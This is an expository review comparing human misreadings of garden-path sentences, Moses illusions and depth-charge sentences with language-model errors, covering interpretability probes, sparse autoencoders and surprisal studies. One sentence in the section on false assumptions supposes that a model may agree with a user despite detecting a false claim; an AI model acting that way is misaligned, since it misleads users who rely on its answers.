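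Poor memory cannot fully explain the errors about Anna either. Readers rarely said she had dressed the baby when the sentence contained a comma, but if they had been forgetting the sentence, they should have done about as badly with the comma as without it. More broadly, Ferreira and Yang warn in *The Problem of Comprehension in Psycholinguistics* that psycholinguists do not yet understand how measures such as reading time relate to what people end up believing a sentence means.

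### Missing an error where there is no ambiguity

People also overlook mistakes in unambiguous sentences. In the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981, someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answer "two", although the ark belonged to Noah, another biblical figure. Ferreira and Patson suggest that people understand the question well enough to recognise the story but not deeply enough to tell the two men apart.

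Most people misread the logic of "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". They hear a warning to take every head injury seriously, but the sentence literally means that we should *ignore* every head injury, however trivial. It has the same structure as "No head injury is too trivial to be treated", which means that we should treat every head injury, however trivial. Psycholinguists call the first sentence a depth-charge sentence. *How do linguistic illusions arise?* (Paape, 2024) cites a 2020 experiment by Paape and colleagues as evidence that almost everyone misreads it, and adds that even trained linguists often struggle to spot the problem.

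These illusions are evidence about how well people check what they hear against facts and logic, not about ambiguity. Someone who is good at spotting double meanings might still answer "two". We also can't tell from that answer whether the person registered the mismatch between Moses and the ark at some level.

### Three explanations

Christianson and colleagues initially proposed that people stop repairing a garden-path sentence too early. Once "played" has a subject, the sentence seems to make sense, and they move on. This fits the theory of good-enough processing, and it explains why people make more errors when they have held the wrong reading for longer. The eye-tracking results favour a modified version, in which readers finish the new structure but leave the old reading in place. Qian and Garnsey accept that their results are compatible with this version.

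Another possibility is that people infer that the speaker meant something else. Speakers do make slips. Ferreira and Patson give the example "I left the briefcase in my cigar", where a sensible listener switches the nouns back. On this account, the listener weighs how likely each message is against how likely a slip would have turned it into the words that arrived:

P(meant | heard) ∝ P(meant) × P(heard | meant)

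A dog biting a man is so much more likely than the reverse that a listener might reasonably suspect a slip in "the dog was bitten by the man". For the sentence about Anna, the reader would have to assume that the writer left out a word, such as "it" before "played". That is possible, and it would explain why a comma after "dressed" helps, since the comma makes this omission less likely. It does not as easily explain why readers make more errors when the noun comes a few words earlier.

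Inference and superficial processing often lead to the same interpretation, but they should differ in whether the person notices an error. Paape showed 356 people odd sentences of up to six kinds, including "The mother gave the candle the daughter," and asked whether they "got" each sentence and whether it was correct. Both kinds of reader should say they got the sentence, but only those who inferred a slip should call it incorrect. Paape concludes from the judgements and response times that inference, superficial processing and a tendency to take the words literally compete within the same person. However, the instructions told people to look out for errors, so they may have noticed more than they would in ordinary reading.

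A third explanation treats misreading as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. In *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, Li and Futrell (2024) suppose that a reader starts from expectations and gradually corrects them as information comes in from the page. At time *t*, the probability that the reader gives to interpretation *w* of input *x* is

p(w | x) ∝ p₀(w) × e^(−λtd)

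Here p₀(w) is how strongly the reader expected *w* beforehand, *d* is the distance between *w* and the actual input, and λ sets how quickly the input overrides expectations. At the start *t* is zero, so only expectations count. As time passes, interpretations that differ from the input become less likely relative to those that match it.

Their main example is a storyteller who can turn any incident into "an amusing antidote". The expected word is "anecdote", which differs from "antidote" by two letters, so *d* is 2 for "anecdote" and 0 for "antidote". If the reader expected "anecdote" 1,000 times as strongly as "antidote", the two words become equally probable when e^(2λt) reaches 1,000, or when λt is about 3.5. A reader who moves on before then will probably misread the word as "anecdote".

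Li and Futrell measure depth of processing in bits, as the distance between the reader's current beliefs and their initial expectations. Fully processing a word takes as many bits as the word's surprisal, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. In their simulation, the reader first misreads "antidote" as "anecdote" and switches to the correct word at a depth of around 5 bits. Effort is the rate at which depth increases, and in this example it peaks twice, first as the reader settles on "anecdote" and again as they switch to "antidote". Readers move on when effort falls low enough. If they move on between the two peaks, they keep the misreading.

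The model correctly ranked three kinds of garden-path sentence by how much they slowed about 2,000 readers. It includes inference about slips as a special case, so the two explanations are not really rivals. The model adds an account of when a reader stops. It also implies that readers should be more accurate when they take more time, but Qian and Garnsey found no reliable sign of this at "ran into". Readers could, however, have spent the extra time elsewhere in the sentence. For sentences like the one about Anna, a repair that leaves the old reading in place currently fits the evidence best.

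### Registering a conflict without reporting it

Readers did not doubt their wrong answers. In the comma experiment, Christianson and colleagues had students rate their confidence in their answers from 1 to 4. For garden-path sentences with verbs like "dress", confidence averaged 3.14 for wrong answers and 3.12 for right ones.

Ferreira and Patson describe another experiment, in which researchers asked people directly whether anything was wrong with a sentence. Some of the sentences had no correct reading, such as "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant." "Fixed" needs an object and "hit" needs a subject, and the car cannot be both. When participants reread, they concentrated on "fixed" and "the car", the source of the conflict. Yet they judged about a third of these sentences grammatical, far more than for ordinary ungrammatical sentences. Ferreira and Patson do not say whether people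 looked back just as much at the sentences they accepted. The brain recordings do allow that kind of comparison for the hunting sentences. The response to "ran" was about as large before wrong answers as before right ones.

So a person can register a conflict and still not report it, even when asked a question that gives them the chance. Registering that "ran" does not fit also doesn't amount to noticing an ambiguity, since a reader can stumble over the word and recover without realising that the opening could be read in two ways.

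## Do language models misread the sentences that people misread?

People who read "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" often believe afterward that Anna dressed the baby. Researchers can test language models by giving them sentences like this one and asking, for example, whether Anna dressed the baby. Many models wrongly answer "yes", but that answer can come from a sensible guess as well as from a misreading, and the best-known tests don't distinguish between the two.

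### The same test for people and models

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested three compatible explanations of why people misunderstand "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The first is that the grammar leads readers to take the deer as the object of "hunted", and they never fully correct this reading. The second is that readers infer that the man hunted the deer because this is plausible, wherever the deer appears in the sentence. The third is that "hunted" leaves readers looking for what was hunted, whereas "the boy washed" is complete without an object.

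Each explanation predicts that a different change will reduce errors. Moving the deer to the front ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") removes the garden path. Replacing the deer with a child makes the hunt implausible. Another change is to use a verb like "washed", which needs no object. The researchers used 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunted", each in four versions, and 24 sets with verbs like "washed" or "rolled", each in two versions.

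People saw the words one at a time, for half a second each, and then had five seconds to answer a question. Each person read only one test sentence, so nobody could learn to expect a trick. They got 95.4% of simple questions right, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37.0% of questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" Making the hunt implausible helped more than reordering the sentence.

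The models received a few worked examples, then each sentence and question in full. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 78%, followed by one of Google's Gemma models at 74%. The six types of sentence had much the same order of difficulty for the models, even small ones, as for people. Larger models matched people more closely on which individual sentences were hard, while further training to follow instructions made little difference.

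### When "yes" is a sensible answer

As with Harry and his steak, "yes" is a reasonable guess about the man and the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", but like earlier studies, they count "no" as right and "yes" as wrong. The problem is obvious in sentences such as "The violin went out of tune while Jerry played", where anyone who concludes that Jerry played the violin is marked wrong.

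That violin sentence is one of the reordered ones, which contain no garden path. A garden-path effect should therefore appear as more errors in the original order than in the reordered one. The 78% and 37.0% figures average over both orders, so they can't show this difference. The table gives the average probability of a correct answer for four of the models, using only sentences in which the event was plausible.

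| Model | "hunted", garden path | "hunted", reordered | "washed", garden path | "washed", reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 16% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 23% | 33% | 51% | 87% |
| o1-preview | 68% | 44% | 92% | 99% |

With verbs like "hunted", GPT-4o and o1-preview did better on the garden-path sentences than on the reordered ones, so the garden path cannot explain most of their errors. Verbs like "washed" give much cleaner evidence because they leave less room for guessing. With these verbs, all four models did worse on the garden-path sentences than on the reordered ones. GPT-4 did much worse, while o1-preview lost only about 7 points. Similarly, reordering clearly helped people with verbs like "washed", but with verbs like "hunted" and a plausible object, the improvement was not statistically reliable.

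The researchers also asked for paraphrases, as others had done with people. They had models split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A program marked the answer wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Nearly all the models got over 90% of the reordered sentences right, and all of them did worse on the garden-path sentences. This supports a real garden-path effect, because it shows the models were not simply adding the deer because hunters hunt deer. However, the words "hunted the deer" appear in a row only in the garden-path version, so a model that carelessly copied phrases when splitting the sentence would make the same error.

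The image generator DALL-E 3 also drew a boy washing a dog for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", but drew the scene correctly when the dog came first in the sentence. The researchers sorted its pictures by hand and found that those for garden-path sentences more often combined the two readings. However, an image generator is a different kind of system from a chatbot.

### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

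*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) extended the test to 31 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and to seven kinds of difficult sentence. GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the four kinds of garden-path sentence and 93.7% on the other three. These three included sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", which people find very hard to hold in memory. The researchers suggest that models have enough memory for such sentences but, like people, have trouble discarding a wrong interpretation.

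The scoring may be a simpler explanation for at least some of the difference. On the plausible "hunted" sentences, GPT-5 scored 32% with the garden path and 27% without it. People scored 13% and 19%, so even in the clear order about four in five failed to give the answer counted as correct. In another type of item, the sentence is "The policeman saw the lights were off", the question is whether the policeman saw the lights, and "yes" is scored as wrong.

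Sentences like "The chef hired last month worked overtime" are a better test. Readers may at first think the chef did the hiring, but once they understand the sentence, they have little reason to guess that the chef hired anyone. GPT-5 made garden-path errors on such sentences, answering 65% of questions correctly, compared with 98% when "which was" removed the ambiguity. The o3 model made few such errors, answering 95% and 100% correctly.

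Those GPT-5 scores come from its low-effort setting. At high effort, where it writes more reasoning before answering, its score rose by 29 points on sentences like the one about the chef and by 55 points on the hunting sentences. But it still did worse on the reordered hunting sentences than on the garden-path ones. Much of the 55-point gain may therefore come from GPT-5 detecting that the sentence does not state what the man hunted, rather than from correcting a misreading.

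Newer models have replaced all the OpenAI models in these two studies, including GPT-5, and the tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. GPT-4's large errors don't show how current models perform, and the small errors made by o1-preview and o3 suggest that the problem was already shrinking.

### Reading while doing sums

According to the theory of good-enough processing, people rely more on plausibility when they have little effort to spare. Sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" can test this, because the grammar gives an absurd meaning and a reader who favours plausibility will think the bartender did the blending. These sentences are not ambiguous, so they test shallow processing but not whether anyone notices a second reading.

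*What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024), an early attempt to weaken a model's processing, compared 24 versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The versions differed in their numbers of layers and attention heads, the components that let one token draw on information from others. The researchers expected versions with fewer of either to make more human-like mistakes. Versions with fewer layers behaved about as much like people as the full model did, which suggests that human-like errors don't require a deep network. The results for attention heads did not fit the prediction.

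A model could match their human data without favouring plausible meanings. The 304 participants showed little preference for plausible meanings themselves, answering 87.9% of questions about plausible sentences correctly and 85.4% about implausible ones. Most of their mistakes were saying "yes" when the answer was "no". Since the questions reused words from the sentences, people may have said "yes" because the words were familiar.

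Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, left the models intact and gave them a second task. They inserted additions between the words of a sentence, producing text that began "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". In one condition, the model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. In another, it saw the same mixed text but could ignore the sums, and in a third, it saw only the sentence. If arithmetic makes a model rely on plausibility, its accuracy should drop mainly for implausible sentences, and mainly when it solves the sums.

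OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini each showed this pattern in four of the six sentence constructions. The effect was statistically detectable but very small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. The other four models, including GPT-4.1, did about as badly when they only had to ignore the sums, which suggests that the mere presence of the sums caused their errors. All seven models are now out of date.

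The mistakes resemble human ones. GPT-4o often failed on sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail," which suggests a bartender blending a cocktail if "was" and "by" are ignored. Similarly, some people read "the dog was bitten by the man" and think the dog did the biting.

Emura and Sugawara also tested 33 people, using only one-digit sums, and kept the data from the 14 who met the same accuracy requirements as the models. These 14 were less accurate on implausible sentences, by 2.5 percentage points when they only read, 3.5 points when they ignored the sums and 6.4 points when they solved them. The gap widened as predicted, but the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

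It is also unclear what the arithmetic uses up in a model. A person doing sums has less working memory left for the sentence, but a model runs every token through the same layers whatever the task. The model also has to produce numbers before it answers the question, and that extra text could be a distraction. Emura and Sugawara accept that other prompts might give different results and cannot explain why GPT-4o behaved differently from GPT-4.1.

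### False assumptions in questions

People who answer "two" to the Moses question have overlooked a false assumption. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on questions of this type, such as one about which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, when the church is in Barcelona. The model gave the tempting answer, in this case Antoni Gaudí, to 72% of the questions. GPT-3 is now several generations old. An answer of "Gaudí" also does not prove that a model missed the error, because the model may lack the information that the church is in Barcelona, or it may have ignored a slip that hardly affects the question.

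Comparing different questions about the same facts is more informative. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, on 25 facts and falsehoods about them. When a question assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for between one and four. Minerva therefore had the information to reject most of the falsehoods, but usually didn't use it when the question was about something else. The Moses question misleads people in much the same way, since it asks about the animals, not who built the ark.

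*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the Moses question to define a "semantic illusion" in models: a confident wrong answer to a question that the model gets right when the wording or settings change. The paper notes that such illusions have not been widely explored in language models. Its definition also covers ordinary factual errors, and a wrong answer qualifies if the model gets the question right even once. Across 30 rewordings, a Gemma model answered the typical question in this category correctly only 17% of the time, and a Llama model 13%. Some of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so one success is weak evidence that the model knew the fact all along.

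Results vary widely for questions that contain other false assumptions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested 110 of these questions on a model that runs on a user's own device, and the model confidently answered 69% of them. Comparable Gemma, Llama and Ministral models confidently answered about 26%, 13% and 7%. Some of the questions were about things that do not exist, and a model might answer those out of ignorance rather than because it overlooked something it knew.

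Questions that people ask in real life can be harder to judge. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two halves apart. When the researchers asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, directly whether each question's premise was sound, its average score was 0.93 for sound premises and 0.84 for false ones.

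Reasoning before answering reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question presupposed a false claim. From the weakest level to the strongest, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B fell from 80% to 55% with reasoning and from 75% to 37% without it. Some wrong answers may come from the model agreeing with the user despite detecting that the claim is false, so these figures do not measure only missed errors.

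Models do not fall for every illusion that fools people. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four older models on three illusions, using the probabilities the models gave to words and sentences, and found no consistent human-like pattern. When Amouyal and colleagues instead asked questions about depth-charge sentences, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored," GPT-4o's accuracy was close to people's (32% compared with 28%), while GPT-5 answered 83% correctly.

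### Why the same mistake can have different causes

The people in these experiments had to rely on memory, because "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" had disappeared from the screen by the time they answered. A model still has the whole sentence available when it answers, so forgetting the sentence, which may explain some human errors, can't explain a model's errors in the same way. The model may instead have learned from human writing that boys wash dogs, or it may tend to answer "yes".

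Although a standard language model has all the words available, it computes the hidden states for "the dog" before it reaches "barked" and does not revise them afterwards. At later tokens, the model can use the whole sentence, but it still draws on hidden states that it computed while "the dog" looked like the object of "washed".

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested whether the abandoned reading persists in language models. After a garden-path sentence, Ding gave models a new fragment, such as "While the nurse washed", and measured whether they preferred to treat "the baby" as the object of the verb or as the start of a new clause. The garden-path sentence made the object reading more likely, about three-quarters as much as a sentence in which the noun really was an object. Ding compared sentences with matching verbs and punctuation, so a tendency to omit commas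 could not explain most of this effect.

He then replaced the hidden states for "the deer" in the hunting sentence with those from a version that has a comma after "hunted", where the deer is the subject from the start. This removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models he altered, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Ding compares his result to the theory that people build the correct structure but keep the wrong one alongside it. The outcome is similar, but the model keeps the wrong reading because it never revises the earlier hidden states, and there is no reason to think that human memory works that way.

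The leftover reading may not cause the model's wrong answers. Ding's models answered that the man hunted the deer more often after the garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma, and more often still when the description of the deer was longer, as people do. If the leftover reading caused these errors, the sentences with the strongest trace of it should have produced the most wrong answers. Ding found no such relationship in the ten models that could answer the control questions. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15.

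Inferring a lack of understanding from a mistake is no safer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that people make predictable errors too, including the Moses error, and nobody concludes that people cannot understand language. To find out why a model goes wrong, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the errors change. For the garden-path errors, they could replace the hidden states for "the dog", as Ding did for "the deer", and ask the model whether the boy washed the dog.

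## Do language models keep several readings open?

Ding's experiments concern what remains of a wrong reading after a later word rules it out. A model may also have had the right reading available all along. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and keeping both readings open improves those predictions.

### Why keeping both readings helps prediction

Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", a model gives a weight of 0.9 to the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb, and 0.1 to the reading in which someone feeds lamb to her. The probability of the next word, *w*, is its average probability under the two readings, with each reading counted according to its weight:

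P(w) = Σₛ P(w | s) × P(s)

Here *s* stands for each possible reading. Timkey and colleagues point out that summing over every possible structure in this way gives the most accurate prediction. If "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the first reading and 0.3 under the second, its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, and its surprisal is about 5 bits. A reader who had committed to the first reading would give "was" a probability of 0.001, for a surprisal of about 10 bits.

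Training penalises a model for the surprisal of the words that come next. Suppose its weights on the two readings are accurate, so that one in ten of these sentences continues with a word like "was". Committing to the first reading adds 5 bits of surprisal in those sentences, or 0.5 bits averaged over all the sentences. In the other nine, it lowers surprisal by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, because the model no longer gives the second reading any probability. That reduction is only 0.14 bits on the same average, so the model does better by keeping both readings.

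Once "was" appears, the second reading accounts for 0.03 of the 0.0309, so its weight rises from 10% to about 97%. The model doesn't have to go back and build a new structure to make this shift. About 3 of the 5 bits of surprisal measure the shift between readings. The other 2 arise because "was" was not certain under either reading.

The formula describes the best prediction, but a model could reach the same number without representing either structure. It might have learned only that "was" follows openings like this about 3% of the time. Word probabilities alone can't rule this out, so researchers have also looked at hidden states.

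### Looking for both readings inside a model

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies two small models, Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2b (about 2 billion). One of its sentence openings is "After the politician signed the bill". The bill may be what the politician signed, and then a comma could come next, or it may be the subject of a new clause, and then "was" could come next. Changing "signed" to "rejected" leaves only the first reading, and changing it to "arrived" leaves only the second.

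When the verb changed, the models adjusted the probabilities of the comma and "was" in the right direction. With "signed", they favoured the comma. With "The guitarist knew the song", they favoured "was" over a full stop. They therefore favoured the reading in which the guitarist knew something about the song. The researchers dropped a third type of sentence, built like "The girl fed the lamb", because neither of the compared tokens was likely enough to be informative.

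They then tried to find out what produced these preferences. The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret individually, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list. If *x* is the hidden state, the autoencoder computes

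f = ReLU(A(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Bf + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Training sets A, B, b and c to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to *x*, with a penalty for using many non-zero entries in *f*. Each entry in *f* is called a feature. Because few features are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the object of a verb. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The autoencoders for Pythia had 32,768 features each.

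A feature can be active without affecting the model's prediction, so Hanna and Mueller also scored each one by its causal effect. The most direct way would be to set the feature to zero and see how much the gap between the probabilities of the comma and "was" changes. Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the change as

effect ≈ a × average slope

where *a* is how active the feature is, and the slope is how quickly the gap changes as that activity changes. They averaged the slope over ten points between zero and *a*, since it can vary along the way. They kept the features with the largest effects and labelled them by hand.

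In the later layers, many of these features had to do with grammar. Some detected subjects, some detected objects, and one was active wherever a subordinate clause could end. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause could end at "signed" or at "bill", depending on the reading. But most of the features in Pythia only detected particular words. One responded to "the" and shifted the model's preference, although "the" gives no reason to favour either reading. Some other features seemed to be active at random.

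To check that they had labeled the features correctly, the researchers turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at "bill", and adjusted the features that detect the end of a clause. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no such effect. The result also held for nearly 8,000 other sentences of the same type, and a similar intervention worked on Gemma.

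For each type of sentence, more than half of the features favouring each reading were active in Pythia, on average, before the sentence resolved the ambiguity. At least some sentences must have activated features for both readings at once, because if every sentence had activated features for only one reading, the two averages would add up to no more than 100%.

The researchers also trained probes to predict which grammatical structure the model was representing, and the probes gave some probability to both readings. But they usually did so even when the verb allowed only one, so part of the spread must come from the probes' own errors. The feature test used only ambiguous openings, so it doesn't show how often features for an impossible reading are active in unambiguous sentences.

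### Using the readings to answer questions

If a model keeps both readings, it might use them to answer questions about what the sentence meant. Hanna and Mueller tested this with questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." Pythia gave the same answer to every question, so they focused on Gemma, which answered 71% or 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of sentence.

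The researchers found the features that most affected Gemma's answers and compared them with those that had most affected its choice of next word. The overlap was 0% for sentences like the one about the guitarist and 0.2% for those like the one about the politician. Turning the next-word features up or down barely changed the answers. The features that most affected the answers had little to do with grammar. Many promoted "yes" or "no", and the "yes" features were often active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

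This fits Ding's finding that the strength of a model's leftover reading did not predict its wrong answers. It also complicates the comparison with people, because psycholinguists debate whether readers repair their first structure or analyse the sentence again, and Gemma appears to have done neither when answering. A larger model with better comprehension might do one or the other.

### How far to trust the features

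The features that Hanna and Mueller labelled explain only part of what the models did. To measure how much, they switched off the other features, apart from those in the earliest layers, and calculated

faithfulness = (gap with selected features − gap with none) / (gap in the full model − gap with none)

A score of 1 means the selected features reproduce the model's preference exactly. None of the scores was close to 1.

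| Model | Sentence type | Selected features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | politician … bill | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | guitarist … song | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | politician … bill | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | guitarist … song | 179 | 0.07 |

The score of 3.48 means that the selected features produced a preference more than three times as strong as the full model's. The researchers think they missed many features that favour the politician signing the bill. A score close to 1 would have required hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The selected features therefore can't be used to work out how much weight the model gives each reading, but these scores don't undermine the finding that some features favour each reading and affect the next word.

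Sparse autoencoders also have a more general problem, which is that researchers usually have no independent way to check whether the model really uses a feature or the feature is a by-product of the reconstruction (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026). Altering features helps identify those that have no effect. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70m more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form.

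Standard autoencoders can also make a model look more committed to the wrong reading of a garden-path sentence than it is. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which Mueller co-wrote, shows that these autoencoders implicitly assume that the features at one word are independent of those at earlier words, but a sentence's structure depends on the connections between them. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, and the old are the ones manning the boat. When the researchers grouped the words by the similarity of their features in Gemma-2-2b, the standard autoencoder's grouping matched the misleading reading, in which "the old man" is a person. They then used a method that separates what the context predicts from what each word adds, and the predictable part matched the correct reading.

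### Are people more surprised because they keep fewer readings?

If models keep more readings open than people do, a word that rules out the favourite reading should be less unexpected for them. Reading times seem to support this. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset", people spend over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than when "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, those words have about 4 bits more surprisal in the ambiguous version. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit of GPT-2's surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds to people's reading times, so its surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, while the real slowdown is nearly 40 times as long.

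Timkey and colleagues tested whether the number of readings explains the difference. They could not set that number directly in GPT-2, so they trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, models that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. These models can keep a fixed number of the most probable structures, or parses, and calculate the next word's probability by summing over only those. The researchers varied the number from 1 to 1,000. They used people's reading times on ordinary sentences to convert surprisal into milliseconds.

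Models that kept fewer parses generally predicted larger slowdowns, and the largest came with 2 to 10 parses. The exception was a single parse, which gave the smallest slowdown. That parse was often poor even when the sentence was clear, so the next word was about equally surprising in the ambiguous and clear versions. Every predicted slowdown was far smaller than the human one, even when the researchers removed every parse containing the correct reading and left the model with only the wrong one.

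Limiting the parses was not enough because it added too little surprisal. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 300 milliseconds requires 150 extra bits. In the example at the start of this section, committing to the first reading added only 5 bits, or about 10 milliseconds. To add 150 bits, the three words together would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the clear one. The models did not assign "was" nearly so low a probability, even though it makes no grammatical sense if the girl is feeding the lamb.

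A strict limit on parses would also make the predictions worse for ordinary sentences. Surprisal matched people's reading times for these sentences better when the models kept more parses, with little improvement beyond about 25. If people had a fixed limit, the same number should work best for both kinds of sentence.

Timkey and colleagues think the slowdown that surprisal doesn't explain probably comes from a separate process in which people reanalyse the sentence. They cite a 2025 eye-tracking study in which surprisal accounted for the slowdown when readers did not look back at earlier words, but greatly underestimated how often the unexpected word made them look back.

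In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) argue that surprisal could still explain these effects even though existing models fail to. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the slowdown on the word after the unexpected one, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it predicted 73% to 83%. Training on one type of sentence also improved predictions for the others, and the model got better at predicting reading times for ordinary text.

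The model became worse at predicting words, though, as expected when training rewards it for finding some of them more surprising. The researchers also worry that such flexible models could be made to fit almost any reading times, which would make surprisal theory impossible to disprove. But they found a limit, since the same kind of training captured at most 22% of one effect that psycholinguists usually attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator".

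Neither study shows how many readings people keep. If surprisal can be made to fit the slowdown, people might hold both readings and give the second very little weight. If it can't, they might hold one reading and rebuild it, or hold both and still need time to look back. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what changed inside GPT-2, so the extra surprisal does not necessarily mean that the model had stopped representing the second reading.

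### Sentences that stay ambiguous

Unlike a garden-path sentence, "Bachi usually meets two professors" stays ambiguous. He may meet the same two each time, or a different pair. The continuation "He likes those two professors" fits only the first reading, and "It's a different pair each time" fits only the second.

Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, used such continuations to test whether models give weight to both readings. They paired each ambiguous sentence, S, with a similar control sentence, C, that allows only the first reading. If F₁ is the continuation that fits both sentences and F₂ the one that fits only the ambiguous sentence, the score is

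α = log [P(F₁ | C) / P(F₂ | C)] − log [P(F₁ | S) / P(F₂ | S)]

The score is positive if F₂ is more acceptable relative to F₁ after the ambiguous sentence than after the control. It compares the two continuations with each other and across sentences because one continuation may simply be more common than the other.

On 110 sets of sentences, the average score was positive for every model, including the smallest GPT-2. The Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, had positive scores for 85% to 92% of the sets. A model that made no distinction between the ambiguous and control sentences would have positive scores for about half of them. So the Llama 2 models usually allowed for the second reading, although the score doesn't measure how much weight they gave it.

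The score also doesn't show that a model has worked out two separate readings. The model might instead have an unresolved reading that records the meetings and the number of professors but not whether the professors are the same people. Either continuation would then be acceptable. On this point, Hanna and Mueller's features are better evidence of two readings, because a subject detector and an object detector correspond to different structures.

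Models can also weight the readings differently from people. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, gave seven small models stories that supported one reading or the other, then measured the surprisal of an ambiguous sentence. For "Every child climbed a tree", the English results favoured stories in which the children climbed different trees, which is also the reading people prefer. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which a single child climbed all the trees, but surprisal for GPT-2 and Llama tended to be lower after a story in which different children climbed them. The stories also differed in wording, which may have contributed to this result.

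Training a model to follow instructions may make it more likely to commit to one reading. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models translate Chinese sentences into English. They measured how much a model's translations varied in meaning using semantic entropy, which is highest when the translations divide evenly among different meanings. Semantic entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences, but training the models to follow instructions reduced it. For some ambiguous sentences, the versions without this training covered more of the possible meanings.

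That fits Su and Cardie's suspicion that chatbot training rewards direct answers. Even where the translations vary, each can usually express only one meaning, so a user who asks for a single translation would not see the others.

### Why having two readings is different from noticing them

Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it, and they leave open whether models recognise it. The formula for the next word shows how a model could represent an ambiguity without recognising it. The model can find the probability of "was" by multiplying and adding, without working out that there are two readings or how evenly matched they are. If subject and object detectors are active together only in ambiguous sentences, the model does register the ambiguity. To report it, the model would also need something that responds when both detectors are active.

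Next-word prediction rewards that extra step only when the text later addresses the ambiguity, for example in a pun or a request for clarification. Such requests may be rare in some kinds of text. The Minecraft builders, for instance, almost never asked which object the architect meant.

A model's prediction of the next word can be uncertain even when the text so far isn't ambiguous. Hundreds of words could follow "The man ate the", but that phrase doesn't have hundreds of readings. A monitor that flagged ambiguity whenever the prediction was uncertain would therefore raise many false alarms.

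Kamath and colleagues compared the two abilities directly. They took a random sample of their ambiguous sentences and asked models whether it was true that a sentence "may", "may not", "cannot" or "can only" have a given meaning. Guessing would get about half of these right.

| Model | Sets with a positive α | True/false accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 89% | 44% |
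| Llama 2 13B | 92% | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 89% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 59% |
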